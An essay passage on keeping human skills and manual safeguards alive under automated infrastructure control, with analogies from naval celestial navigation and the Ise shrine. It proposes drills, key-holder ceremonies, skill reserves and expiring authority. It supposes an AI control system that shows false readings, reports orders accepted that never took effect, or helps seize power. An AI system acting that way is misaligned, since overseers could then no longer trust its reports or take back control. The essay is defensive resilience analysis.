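In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. The Navy stopped all such training in 2006. It brought lessons back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy followed in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. The Capital Gazette, the local newspaper, reported that students would get three hours of lessons, which could teach them the idea but would hardly prepare them to navigate across an ocean.

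The Navy could easily revive celestial navigation because other people had kept the skill. Merchant officers still had to learn it for their licences, and government astronomers still published yearly tables of star positions. Naval officers also command ships, so they can turn off the satellite receiver and practise. People shut out of every ship, port and observatory could still read a textbook on the method, but they would have no ship to use it on.

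At the Ise shrine in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main buildings every 20 years on a plot next to the old ones. According to tradition, the first rebuilding was in 690. The latest was in 2013, and ceremonies for the next, due in 2033, began in May 2025. The 20-year interval lets a carpenter help as an apprentice in his twenties, lead the work in his forties and advise in his sixties. The old buildings stay up until the new ones are ready, so a delay does not leave the shrine without buildings.

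Rebuilding the Ise shrine requires thousands of cypress logs, tens of billions of yen, and people with the authority to demolish sound buildings. A system that controlled the infrastructure would have no obvious reason to let apprentices take apart a working power station. Civil wars interrupted the Ise rebuilding cycle for more than 120 years in the 15th and 16th centuries, and carpenters later resumed it. This is some evidence that people can recover a lapsed practice, but other Japanese carpenters were still building in wood during the gap. If every related trade had died out, the shrine's records might not have been enough to resume the rebuilding.

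### Rebuilding after a breakdown

A breakdown immediately ends central control and most of people's exclusion from the controls. But people lose the system's services before they have learned to replace them, so they have to restore water and food before their reserves run out, and only then can they work on power stations and factories.

Researchers have mostly studied recovery from other disasters, such as nuclear war and pandemics. In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez examined collapses that would kill up to 99.99% of people. She thought even these were very unlikely to lead directly to extinction, partly because survivors would be widely spread and would inherit supplies. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also thinks civilisation would probably recover from most collapses.

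Estimates of the smallest population that could keep itself going vary widely, and often come from studies of long space voyages. Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 travellers in 2014, while Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 could be enough with careful control of who has children with whom. Most imagined collapses leave far more survivors than either estimate. Industry needs far more people than these minimums, because some have to make tools while others grow food.

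People who are optimistic about recovery usually assume that the survivors will include experts. Suppose one person in 10,000 can run a power station. If a pandemic kills 99% of eight billion people at random, the 80 million survivors will include about 8,000 who can. But after a controlling system has run everything for a century, nobody would know how, even if all eight billion people survived its breakdown. Printed books would help, since paper can last for centuries, unlike most hard disks, but they would not contain the experts' tacit knowledge.

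Metals should be easier to find than they were the first time, because earlier generations have already mined and refined them. A ruined city is a rich source of steel and copper. Recycling aluminium takes about 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore. A controlling system that had mined for centuries would leave even more scrap, unless it had scattered the materials too thinly to collect.

Energy is the main point of dispute. Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859 at a depth of about 21 metres, and people have since used up much of the easily reached oil. Lewis Dartnell argued in a 2015 essay that industrialising again without coal would be very difficult at best, though perhaps possible with charcoal and water power. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, but forests grow slowly, so charcoal might support only a small industry. MacAskill counts this concern as a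 reason to leave coal in the ground. Thick coal seams still lie near the surface in some places, but survivors on another continent might be unable to reach them.

It is unclear from history whether industry would return. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, which suggests that survivors would do so again. Industrialisation began in one place and spread from there, so nobody knows how likely it was. Survivors would at least know that industrial machines were possible, which 17th-century inventors did not. If the controlling system broke down, those who survived the first winter would also have working machines to take apart.

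### Safeguards that have to exist beforehand

Sienicki and Sienicki say that people should develop the capacity to recover from a crisis before one happens. They suggest that researchers estimate narrower quantities than the risk of extinction, such as the chance of noticing dangerous behaviour in time, the chance that an intervention then works, and the chance of recovering from a disruption.

Suppose people have a 90% chance of noticing a dangerous failure, an 80% chance of stopping it once they notice, and a 70% chance of recovering if they don't stop it. They would then stop 72% of dangerous failures and recover from 70% of the rest, so about 8% would do lasting harm. Raising the chance of recovery to 90% would cut this to about 3%. The calculation underestimates lasting harm if the same few engineers do all three jobs, because losing them would lower all three chances.

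A separate set of manual controls is the most direct safeguard. The owner has to pay for handwheels, switches and people to maintain them every year, but benefits only in an emergency, which may come under a different owner. The European Union's AI Act will require that people can safely stop high-risk AI systems, including safety components in water and electricity supply. The joint guidance on AI in operational technology from December 2025 also recommends human oversight and failsafe arrangements. Stopping the system doesn't keep water flowing, so a proper test would have a crew disconnect the network and supply a district by hand for longer than its stored water would last. CISA advises companies to assume in their emergency plans that the control system is actively working against safe operation, so the test should also include screens that show false readings.

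Rehearsing shutdowns would test the rest of the response. E-ISAC and SANS recommend practising how to cut off remote access quickly, keeping spare parts for essential devices, and learning to run the grid as separate islands that crews can restore one by one. A drill takes staff time and may cause a real outage. Managers have a strong reason to avoid drills because they would be blamed for the outage.

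It also takes many drills to show that a shutdown is safe. If a district's crew succeeds in 20 out of 20 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, because a crew that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 drills without a failure, which would take ten districts two and a half years if each held one drill a month. Even then, the drills would show little about a failure that hit all ten districts at once.

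Internet administrators already renew credentials in public. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, holds a ceremony about four times a year at which trusted people from several countries help operate the key that secures the top level of the domain name system. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by four days. Staff found the fault because they had to open the safe, and they had left enough time to repair it. In 2025 ICANN published a replacement for the main key, which is due to take over in October 2026.

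A government could adopt the same routine for a controlling system. The ceremonies would cost little beyond travel and secure rooms, but each one would give thieves an opportunity, and a minister who trusted the present key-holders might see no need to replace them. To test the arrangement, new key-holders should give a harmless order each year, and an inspector should confirm at the plant that it took effect rather than rely on a message from the system that it had accepted the order.

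Buying from several suppliers keeps a rival operator in business. MacAskill proposes this for military AI, to make a seizure of power harder. For infrastructure, buyers would lose bulk discounts and have to do a lot of work to make different systems compatible. Each utility saves money by choosing the most popular product, even if the country would be safer with a mixture. Regulators could turn off one supplier's controllers in a region to see whether the others could take over. They should also test every supplier's system on the same difficult cases, since products with different names may share the same faults.

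A skill reserve would work like an army reserve, with members spending a few weeks a year running real plants. If a country of 50 million people paid 5,000 reservists £8,000 a year each, this would cost £40 million a year, or 80p per person. Persuading the plants' owners would probably be harder than finding the money, because they would have to let less practised people take over from a system that does the job better. MacAskill suggests, for a different purpose, that international rules could require people to supervise work done by robots. Such rules might preserve some skills, although a supervisor who only watches may learn little. The country could test the reserve by calling up members without warning and having them restart a plant with no help from the controlling system. Some members should be under 30, so that the reserve still has skilled people when its founders are gone.

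Expiry dates on delegated authority would force people to decide again whether they want the system. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them, for example after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill adds that the limit could be an amount of computation instead of a date, which might suit an AI that makes centuries' worth of decisions in a year.

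MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements. After five years they started to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, because they would have a chance to change an arrangement they disliked. The members still had their own governments, lawyers and engineers when that chance came, but people shut out of an automated system's controls might not.

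He acknowledges that people could spend huge resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal. An expiry date, like a built-in shutdown date, is dangerous unless the law specifies who takes over and those people are ready. One solution is to stagger the dates. If a country had 20 districts and the system's authority over each one expired in a different year, then each year a local crew could run one district for a month before its residents voted on renewal. The rest of the country could send help if the crew failed. Each district would get this practice only once in 20 years, so its crew would need regular drills in between. If officials kept cancelling the month of local control because no crew could manage it, voters would know they had already lost the option not to renew.
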